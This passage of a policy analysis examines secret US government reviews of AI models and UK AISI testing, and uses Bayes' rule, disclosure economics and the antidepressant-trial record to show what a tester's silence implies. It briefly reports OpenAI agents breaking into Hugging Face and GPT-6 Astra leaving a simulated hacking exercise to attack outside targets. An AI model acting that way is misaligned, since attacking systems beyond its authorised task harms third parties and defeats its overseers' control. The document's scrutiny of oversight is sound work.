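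The index's only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE is a draft of the order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The four bodies may have no later legal analysis, or it may be at the Justice Department or the NSA, neither of which Protect Democracy sued. The index also includes no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them.

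The index also lists only one version of the framework. Protect Democracy had asked for the text that was complete by 1 August, so the government would not have had to list any later revision.

### How well the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. In the letter, Cairncross's office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with what the official implied in August, that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or the seven pages may include a few classified details, in which case the office should be able to release the rest.

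Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The act would clearly cover a developer's report of a software flaw, but it is less clear why it would cover the government's own rules for reviewing models, unless those rules repeat information a company supplied.

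The government's best case for withholding the names of the trusted partners is under exemption 4, which covers confidential business information. The argument is that the names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence, and companies commonly keep such lists private. Releasing the names could also create a security risk, because a thief who knew which organisations had early access to a powerful hacking model could break into the one with the weakest defences.

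Neither reason would prevent the government from publishing the number of trusted partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them. The criteria matter because early access is a commercial advantage, and Protect Democracy argues that the public cannot currently check whether officials favour particular companies.

Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including drafts, lawyers' advice and communications with the president's advisers. The draft order fits the exemption well, particularly because it includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The framework fits less well because it appears to be a finished document and officials had already shown it to a group of companies. American courts have generally refused to let agencies use the protection for internal deliberations to withhold rules they apply. The government could argue that a voluntary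 framework is not a binding rule, and that the protection for presidential communications can also cover finished documents.

The government has a good case for withholding the draft order and the partners' names, and a weaker one for withholding all seven pages of the framework. It could still win, because judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on national security. The court does not appear to have ruled on the exemptions by early December 2026.

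### Reading results without the rules

When a developer releases a new closed model and nobody mentions a government review, outsiders cannot tell whether one took place or what it found. Officials may have decided that the model was not powerful enough to be covered, or they may have reviewed it and found no serious problem. They may also have found a serious problem and told the developer, which then fixed it or released the model anyway.

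Silence about a new open model is easier to interpret because the framework excludes open models, a rule outsiders know only because someone leaked it. They can be fairly confident that the model has not gone through this review, although CAISI may have tested it separately.

Confirmation that a review had taken place would not show what was tested or what the reviewers found. A model could complete the classified cyber benchmarks without anyone testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Reaching the threshold means only that a model is capable enough to be covered, not that it has failed, and no public account mentions a failing score. A company could truthfully advertise that its model had completed a government review even if the reviewers had found it alarming.

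After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that outside researchers working to prevent another such incident also cannot find out whether the government's review tests for that behaviour. If it does not, a favourable review of OpenAI's next model would be no evidence that the model won't behave the same way.

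Keeping the rules hidden may also affect which models the government sees. Companies that were not briefed may decline to take part because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules. If smaller developers stay away, the government could miss a dangerous model from a company it did not invite. A missing review may then mean only that the developer never saw the rules.

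Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. The following month, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, and outsiders could not tell whether this request followed the framework or was an exception to it.

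## What can be inferred from a testing body's silence

What readers can infer from a testing body's silence about a model depends on which results the body would publish. If UK AISI published every alarming result and nothing else, silence would be reassuring. If ministers had forbidden it to publish anything, silence would provide no information about the model. If it withheld its worst results, silence would be a bad sign. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can quantify these differences.

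### The arithmetic of silence

A reader needs three numbers. One is the prior, the chance that a model has a serious problem before anyone takes the silence into account. The other two are how often the testers stay silent when a model has a serious problem, and how often they stay silent when it has none. The rule combines them like this:

P(problem | silence) = P(silence | problem) × P(problem) ÷ P(silence)

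P(silence) is the total chance of hearing nothing, which is P(silence | problem) × P(problem) + P(silence | no problem) × P(no problem).

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates for CAISI, UK AISI or any real model. Suppose a government tests 1,000 models and 200 of them have a serious problem. The testers stay silent about 10% of the models with a serious problem and 90% of the models without one, which is 20 bad models and 720 good ones. A model the testers have not mentioned therefore has a 20 in 740 chance of a serious problem, or about 3%, compared with 20% for all the models tested.

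The table repeats the calculation for other habits, always starting from the same 1,000 models.

| Testers' habit | Silent about bad models | Silent about good models | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually speak when alarmed | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 3% |
| Publish nothing, under a blanket rule | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% |
| Stay silent after 90% of bad results and 30% of good ones | 180 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 43% |
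| Usually speak when alarmed, but test only half the models | 110 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 13% |
| Usually speak when alarmed, but the test misses half the problems | 100 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 12% |

Under the blanket rule, a testing body's silence gives the reader no new information about whether a model has a serious problem. A reader who put the chance at 20% beforehand has no reason to change that estimate. Readers can easily mistake the silence for an all-clear or for evidence of a cover-up.

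When the testers hide most bad results, the chance that a model with no published report has a serious problem more than doubles. The published reports are also misleading as a group, since 560 of the 580 concern sound models. Someone who read only those reports would think that about 3% of models had a serious problem, when the true figure is 20%.

The last two rows show that silence can be much less reassuring even when the testers are candid. If they examine only half the models, and readers cannot tell which half, silence about any one model lowers the chance of a problem to 13% instead of 3%. A test that misses half the problems has nearly the same effect. Government testers have limited time with each model, so they will probably miss some problems.

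The inference also depends on the prior. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the prior probability that a determined expert could get past a model's safeguards should be close to 100%. If that prior is 95%, silence from testers who usually speak when alarmed lowers the probability only to 68%.

### Why silence counts against a seller

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under certain conditions, a buyer should assume the worst when a seller is silent. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

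Economists call the result unravelling. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the number, can prove it at no cost, cannot lie about it, and wants buyers to think the number is as high as possible.

1. If every seller stays silent, buyers assume the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by revealing their number.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, so they assume 2. A seller with a 3 does better by revealing it.
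3. Only sellers with a 1 or a 2 are still silent, so buyers assume 1.5. A seller with a 2 reveals it.
4. A seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers who hear nothing correctly assume the worst.

If good AI test results came out voluntarily, followed by middling ones, the public could safely assume that any model without a published result had done badly. Nobody would then need a law requiring publication.

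The argument fails if buyers do not know whether the seller has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, used this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm their firms. Suppose there is an even chance that the seller never had the product tested. A buyer who hears nothing must average over untested products, which are worth 3 on average, and tested products that scored 1 or 2, which gives about 2.6. A seller with a 3 still gains by disclosing it, but sellers with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass for untested.

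The seller must also be unable to prove that no test took place. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes uncertainty about how much evidence exists, combined with no way to prove its absence, as a common reason for unravelling to fail. A full list of tested models would remove much of this uncertainty, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published one.

Unravelling also fails when a contract or an official forbids sellers to disclose. Sellers with a 5 then stay silent alongside sellers with a 1, so buyers should go on assuming 3, as under the blanket rule. A ban that covers only some sellers has much the same effect as Dye's uncertainty, because a seller with a poor product can stay silent and pass for one who is not allowed to disclose.

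*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) also lists harm to the speaker as a reason disclosure may fail. CAISI or UK AISI, for example, could lose access to the next model by speaking.

### What changes when a government holds the result

The unravelling theory is about sellers who disclose the quality of their own products. The unravelling starts because a seller with a good product wants buyers to know. CAISI and UK AISI do not sell models, so they lack that motive. They gain very little by announcing that a model did well, and might appear to endorse it, which both institutes took care to avoid in 2024. Good results may go unpublished simply because nobody had a reason to write them up.

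A testing office's silence would be reassuring if bad results reliably became public, but the office has conflicting motives. It may want to warn people, and a dramatic finding helps justify its budget. It also wants to keep its access to models and stay on good terms with the White House or ministers. Outsiders cannot tell from theory which motives are stronger, so they have to look at what the office did in earlier cases.

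Secrecy can also be evidence of a problem when officials have good reasons for it. Suppose they publish harmless results and withhold anything that would help an attacker. This is responsible, but the withheld results will tend to be the worrying ones, as in the table's 43% case. A reader should be more concerned about a model when officials withhold its results on security grounds, even if the reader agrees with that decision.

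The developer, unlike the testing body, has a seller's motive. A company whose model did well in a government test would like customers to know, and could quote the result in its system card. Unravelling could therefore start with the companies. If every developer were free to quote its results, a card that mentioned a government test but not the outcome would be suspicious. But outsiders don't know which results CAISI's agreements allow a developer to quote, so they can't tell whether a company is withholding a bad result or isn't allowed to quote its results.

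### How people read silence in experiments

Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence, and in laboratory experiments many people do not. The best-known study, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), uses a game much like the seller's problem above. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or sends a blank. A receiver then guesses the number. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. In theory, a receiver who gets a blank should guess 1.

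Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, which gave senders a reason to keep withholding. The senders' strategy was reasonable, because their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

Jin and colleagues specify that the weakness appeared "in the absence of repeated feedback". Players who learn the true number after each blank can work out within a few rounds that blanks usually hide low numbers. The public hardly ever finds out what was in an unpublished government test, so people interpreting a testing body's silence are more like the players without feedback.

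Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried to make the inference easier. They had subjects play 30 rounds, with two receivers for each sender. A receiver earned 110 for an exact guess, 90 for being one off and about 57 for being two off, so careless guesses reduced earnings. In one version, the two receivers could discuss the blank in an online chat for up to 60 seconds. In another, the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a food hygiene rating. Most people would probably be suspicious of a restaurant with no rating on the door.

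Neither change made a significant difference to the receivers' guesses. In all versions, they believed the hidden numbers were significantly higher than they really were. The senders also made mistakes, since those with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often. Both sides therefore contributed to the failure of unravelling.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites two field studies, of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards, that found more concealment than the theory predicts. The restaurant result makes it harder to dismiss naivety as confusion about an abstract game.

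Their own experiment is closer to what the two governments do, because it distinguishes saying nothing from choosing what to say. The sender had a pool of evidence about a hidden state of the world and could show the receiver one or three items, depending on the version. The pool contained either exactly that number of items, 10 items, or 50. With a pool of 50, nearly any sender can find a few favourable items.

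Receivers were too optimistic in every version. Their errors were about as large when the sender had hidden evidence as when the sender had picked the best of it, but picking was far more common, so it did more damage overall. Requiring senders to fill their quota would have achieved little when the pool was large, because they were already filling it with their best evidence. By analogy, CAISI could easily satisfy a rule requiring three published reports a year by choosing three convenient ones.

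Some evidence points the other way. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool grew, so they understood roughly what the sender was doing. A minority of senders also held back favourable evidence when it would have given a false impression, which made messages more informative than the theory predicts.

But the players knew the size of the pool. Readers of CAISI's and UK AISI's reports have only old, rough totals, so they will probably do worse.

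People's wishes also affect how sceptical they are. In another set of disclosure games, Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden information concerned the receivers. Compared with when the subject was neutral, receivers were less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it flattered them. Applying this to AI is speculative, but a minister who has praised a company's model, or a manager who has just bought it for the office, may be similarly reluctant to suspect the worst.

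None of these experiments includes a third party that tests someone else's product, or one whose superiors have ordered it to keep quiet. When a tester is banned from disclosing anything, people are right to infer nothing from its silence, though doing so in the laboratory game would be naive. The experiments are good evidence that people infer too little from a seller's silence, but weaker evidence about whether a government's silence reassures them.

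### Unpublished antidepressant trials

Medicine has one of the best measurements of how selective publication affects the evidence. American drug companies submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval, whether or not the results reach a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the agency, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature.

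The FDA's files contained 74 trials, 23 of which had never been published. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 positive, and companies had published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and three were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials seemed positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive.

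These counts provide a real version of the Bayesian example. About half of the trials in the files (36 of 74) had negative or questionable results, compared with 22 of the 23 unpublished trials. Silence about an antidepressant trial was therefore very strong evidence of a poor result, although an ordinary doctor had no list of trials that would show which ones were unpublished.

The missing results made the drugs look better than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same data, gives the difference for each drug. For all 12 drugs, the benefit in the FDA's data was 10% to 41% smaller than the published benefit.

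The smallest difference, 10%, was for fluoxetine (Prozac). All of its trials had published results, so the gap must have come from how the articles reported them. The equivalent for AI would be publishing a report on every model but omitting the worst finding from each. A complete set of reports would therefore not be enough if the testers or developers could still choose what went into them.

Turner's follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), covers 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged 15 of them negative or questionable, and journals reported seven of those accurately, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. Journals still exaggerated the drugs' benefit, but by less than before. In the years between, American law had begun to require companies to register many trials and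 post their results publicly, which probably helped.

Drug companies choose which of their own trials to submit to journals, while a government office chooses which of its AI tests to publish and may have no interest in making a given model look good. The 41% figure therefore cannot be applied to AI testing. The method could be, but Turner and his colleagues were able to measure the bias only because a regulator held a full set of results and outsiders could obtain its files. Nobody outside government has that access to CAISI's evaluations.

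### Three conditions for taking comfort from silence

Silence about a model is reassuring only if people know that a test took place, the testers are free to publish, and they would publish a result that alarmed them. The table applies these conditions to the American office before and after the reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing assessments, and to the British institute in 2026.

| | Do outsiders know that a test took place? | Are the testers free to publish? | Would they publish if alarmed? |
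|---|---|---|---|
| United States, late 2024 | Yes, for two models | Largely, though a developer veto is possible | Probably, but only after release |
| United States, after June 2026 | Only when a developer or a leak reveals it | Apparently not in a report on an American model | No sign that they would |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | For some models | Yes for cyber and behaviour; doubtful for biology | Yes for cyber and behaviour, usually after release |

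The American office came closest to meeting all three conditions in late 2024. OpenAI had disclosed the o1 test, and the two institutes had shown with Sonnet that they would publish an embarrassing result. Even then, a customer could learn little from silence, because the institutes published dull results as well as alarming ones. A customer who found no report on o1 in its first two weeks should have concluded that the staff were still writing it. For models from companies without an agreement, silence probably meant only that the American office had run no pre-deployment test.

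After June 2026 the American case is close to the blanket rule, so silence gives readers little reason to change their earlier estimates, which are better based on British results, private testers and the developers' own cards. One case partly tests whether CAISI would speak if the government were alarmed. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have run tests days before Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline under the export controls of 12 June, though the results seem to have had little influence on that decision. CAISI apparently published nothing about the tests or their results. It was equally silent about American models that the government left alone, so customers could not have used its silence to tell the restricted models from the others.

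Transformer also reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It would be surprising if a capable American team had tested the same safeguards and found nothing. But CAISI may have tested other things, or it may not allow companies to describe its findings, so its silence is not necessarily a bad sign. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the office's new closeness to the White House could lead to its findings being altered or "muted in deference to the tech industry", which would move it towards the 43% case. So far, nobody has shown that it has suppressed a bad result to protect a company.

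UK AISI has shown that it will publish alarming results on hacking and on models that exceed their instructions. If it has tested a model in these areas and published nothing some weeks after release, that is weak evidence that the results were not alarming. It has no such record in biology, so nothing can be inferred from its silence there.

The institute's cyber reports have mostly covered models that set a record or came close to one. Its silence about a new model's hacking skills therefore suggests only that the model is not much better than the strongest models so far, and such a model can still be dangerous.

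It is also often unclear whether a British test took place. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that the White House asked for American tests to come first for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed the request when the article came out. A customer who saw no British report on Opus 5.5 that week could not have known whether the institute had found nothing alarming or had never seen the model.

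A reader could infer more from silence about Gemini 4 Argon, because a minister has confirmed the test. If no report follows, that would be only slightly reassuring about the model's hacking abilities, because the institute has apparently never reported on a Gemini model.

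## How legislators and the public have responded

Developers and officials sometimes announce that a government has tested a model but do not give the result. Some members of Congress and Parliament clearly do not find this reassuring. Much less is known about how the public reacts. Pollsters have asked people what oversight of AI they want, but apparently not what they conclude when a government tests a model and publishes nothing.

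### Public claims that a government tested a model

In an interview published on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He noted that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

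Altman did not claim that Astra had passed a test. In the published interview, he also did not say which agency had examined it, what the agency had found, or whether OpenAI had changed the model as a result. A review could be "productive" whether it uncovered a serious flaw or found nothing, but a listener could easily conclude that officials had checked Astra and were satisfied.

OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cyber capability. The system card it issued that day included the British finding that, in a simulation, the model sometimes left a hacking exercise to attack outside targets. Altman had said that another government had examined Astra, but he had not mentioned the British finding.

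Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, interviewed Altman in front of the lunch guests at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. Their friendly appearance together could have made the review look like an endorsement, though it doesn't show how strict the review was.

On 4 August, officials told companies that the White House would keep the framework's text private but host a public event later that month to promote it, Semafor reported. Without the text, guests would have had to trust that the reviews were good.

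On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, rather than voluntary review alone. Critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic support some regulation because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply.

### British parliamentarians and Gemini 2.5 Pro

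In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, which concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model that March and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Companies at the summit had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in testing their models.

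Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by testers such as UK AISI. But TIME magazine reported that Google had given the institute access only after releasing the model. Google's statement was accurate, but most people would probably have taken it to mean that the institute tested the model before release.

The parliamentarians learned the order of events because a journalist asked. In its memorandum that December, Google promised the institute "priority" access, which does not necessarily mean access before release.

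In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government for most of the information that is still missing. It wanted the government to say which models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, say whether developers had made or refused changes, and name any company that had denied access. Parliament dissolved for an election two days after the committee published its report. The institute has since answered some of these questions, but only for individual models.

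These are the most useful questions any legislators have asked about the tests. A government could answer most of them without revealing any test questions. The committee's questions would also have exposed the ambiguity in Google's statement, because they were specifically about tests before release.

### Senator Budd's request

The first known objection in Congress to the reported halt on CAISI's publications came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. In a letter his office released on 30 June 2026, he asked National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (full text in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress later, to August.

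Budd argued that published findings help outside researchers and the organisations that build benchmarks, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He did not suggest that officials were hiding a danger in an American model, nor did he ask for a list of tests.

The administration could therefore have met much of his request by publishing reports on Chinese models alone. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 17 days after his office published the letter. Neither official's reply appears to be public, so it is unclear whether Budd influenced that decision.

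Budd's letter is the clearest evidence that the lack of publication was enough by itself to bother a legislator, though he saw it mainly as a loss to American research. He belongs to the president's party and wrote before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so neither opposition to Trump nor alarm about that attack can explain the letter.

### The Democrats' letters

On 3 August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to six senior officials about the government's limits on new models. Their letter contains nine questions (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The senators asked what standards officials use, which agencies make the decisions, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to allow. They did not ask the government to publish test results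 in any of the nine questions.

The letter partly explains what happened to Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone. The senators wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

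If that description is right, a finding about safeguards that the public never saw led to the most drastic American intervention so far. The senators did not say who made the finding or whether they had read it. Gillibrand sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have had classified information she could not mention. But judging by the letter, even senators used to handling secrets did not know the rules officials were applying.

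The senators were worried about reliability as well as safety. They argued that customers who cannot predict when the US government will restrict an American model may switch to a Chinese one. As evidence, they wrote that shares in a Chinese developer under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. Many things move share prices, so this is weak evidence about what customers thought. But the argument is reasonable, since a company can believe an American model is safe and still avoid relying on it because it might suddenly become unavailable.

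They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 6 October two Democratic senators wrote again, this time about the industry's influence on the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described that letter as part of "a sustained push for answers". No reply to either letter appears to be public.

At least one demand for openness was not a reaction to CAISI's silence. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked for a hearing at which Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would explain the administration's approach to AI companies. The committee's Democrats released her request on 8 June, the day before the press reported the halt.

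### Suspicion of selective reporting

In mid-September ten members of the House of Representatives, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They warned that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They noted that OpenAI did not learn for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

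This is close to the scepticism that economists recommend when a seller chooses what to disclose, though many people fail to show it in experiments. But the members were writing about incidents that companies had reported, and they had just seen several alarming ones. They may have been less suspicious of a government office such as CAISI, or may not have been thinking about it at all.

The tests do not seem to have reassured the leaders who opposed new rules, either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and that Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Later that month, Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies, according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. In these remarks, neither man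 cited government testing as a reason for confidence.

### The appeal from left and right

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that led the appeal with the Center for Democracy and Technology, published the letter. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right.

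They accepted that the government might need to keep parts of the framework secret, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They argued that Congress needed this information to write AI laws, and that briefing only the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Like the five senators, they asked for the rules of the reviews but not the results.

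They also warned that a confidential framework "threatens to erode public trust". This is plausible, but they gave no evidence that trust had fallen. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that pressure to release the framework had grown since August, especially after the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the concern was about secrecy and how much was about the models.

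A week later, 20 organisations and several individuals wrote to the Senate with the broader complaint that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The letter, also published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for mandatory independent audits. Eight of the 20 organisations, or their affiliates, had also signed the first letter, so counting the two letters separately would exaggerate how many groups had objected.

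### Publication or confidential reports to Congress

None of the main federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. They focus on testing, incident reports and audits, and their publicly known provisions do not clearly require CAISI to publish its test results.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Senate to vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The bill, as introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run the programme, require developers of the most advanced systems to take part, and have the department send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight. It provides for classified testing, so Congress could learn a good deal from the programme even if the public learned little about any particular model.

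The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, may go further on disclosure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it in November to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. A duty to report incidents would not cover a test that found a dangerous ability before anyone misused it.

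*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. Independent experts could help even if they had to keep the results confidential, because they could catch mistakes and would have less reason than CAISI to please the White House or the companies.

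Confidential reports to Congress would let legislators read findings too dangerous to publish, check officials' reasons for secrecy and change the law in response. Developers would also have less to fear from a report limited to a few committees with security clearance than from a public one. If Congress had received the June jailbreak finding, it could have judged whether 18 days of export controls were justified.

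A hospital choosing an AI model would learn nothing from a secret report, and outside researchers could not check it for errors. Legislative committees without technical staff of their own would depend on the people who wrote the report to explain it. Legislators who knew of a serious problem might be unable to tell voters, and the public could take their silence as reassurance.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others briefed senators. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that the Senate released no comprehensive record, so outsiders could not assess the executives' claims. They also say the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That is harder to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations,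 and Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to closed meetings from the beginning.

Customers and researchers, as well as legislators, could read published results. But a law that only required publishing "results" could produce a page of vague sentences like those in OpenAI's account of CAISI's biology tests, so the law would have to specify what each report must contain.

The best remedy is probably for CAISI to publish a short summary for each model on sale and to send congressional committees the details that would help an attacker, along with any results for unreleased models. Committee members could then check whether the summary was fair. The five senators suggested a similar format when they asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex.

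Such a law would need Republican votes, because Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November, four short of the 60 that most legislation requires. But Democrats may not need a law to get the test results. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party will control both chambers from 3 January 2027 and have the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could demand a list of CAISI's evaluations and hold a public hearing on it, although the White House could resist in court.

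It isn't clear that any committee plans to look into CAISI's unpublished tests. The oversight priorities that Lau and colleagues report include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, and government surveillance, but not these tests.

### What opinion surveys measure

The public cares about AI, but that reveals little about how people interpret an unpublished test. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so it would count voters angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills with those worried about biological weapons.

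In a 2025 survey of about 3,500 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. UK AISI has no such power. Some people who hear that it tested a model may assume it could have kept the model off the market, and so feel more reassured than they should.

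Americans seem to prefer testers who are independent of both government and industry. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten said independent experts should conduct AI safety tests, more than chose the government or the companies. A government test may therefore reassure Americans less than an independent one. However, the survey did not cover how people would feel about a test whose result they never saw.

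The closest experiment seems to be a 2023 study of certification labels by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, who surveyed 302 people. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased their trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Such a label is a favourable verdict, but the two government institutes said in 2024 that their results were not. The study did not test whether people treat "the government tested it" as a label. If they do, statements like Altman's will reassure them more than the evidence justifies.

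No public study appears to isolate how a testing body's silence affects trust in an AI model. The letters can't show this either, because people who write to the White House about secrecy are among the least reassured. Five senators signed the August letter, and ten of the 435 House members signed the one in September. Their colleagues may have felt reassured, been busy campaigning, or never heard of CAISI. Some Republicans may also have shared Budd's concern without wanting to criticise the president in public.

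Partisanship also affects what critics say. Three months before the midterm elections, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the administration's policy a "disaster" in her office's press release, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The accompanying letter is much more measured. Her concern may be sincere, but a senator in her position had reason to complain whether or not the silence had changed her view of the models.

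A survey experiment could answer the question fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe the same AI model to four randomly chosen groups. They could tell the first group nothing about testing, the second that the government had tested the model, the third that the government had tested it and declined to publish the result, and the fourth that officials had withheld the result for security reasons. If the second group trusted the model more than the first, the mere mention of a test would be reassuring people. If the third group trusted it as much as the second, people in the third group would be overlooking the missing result.
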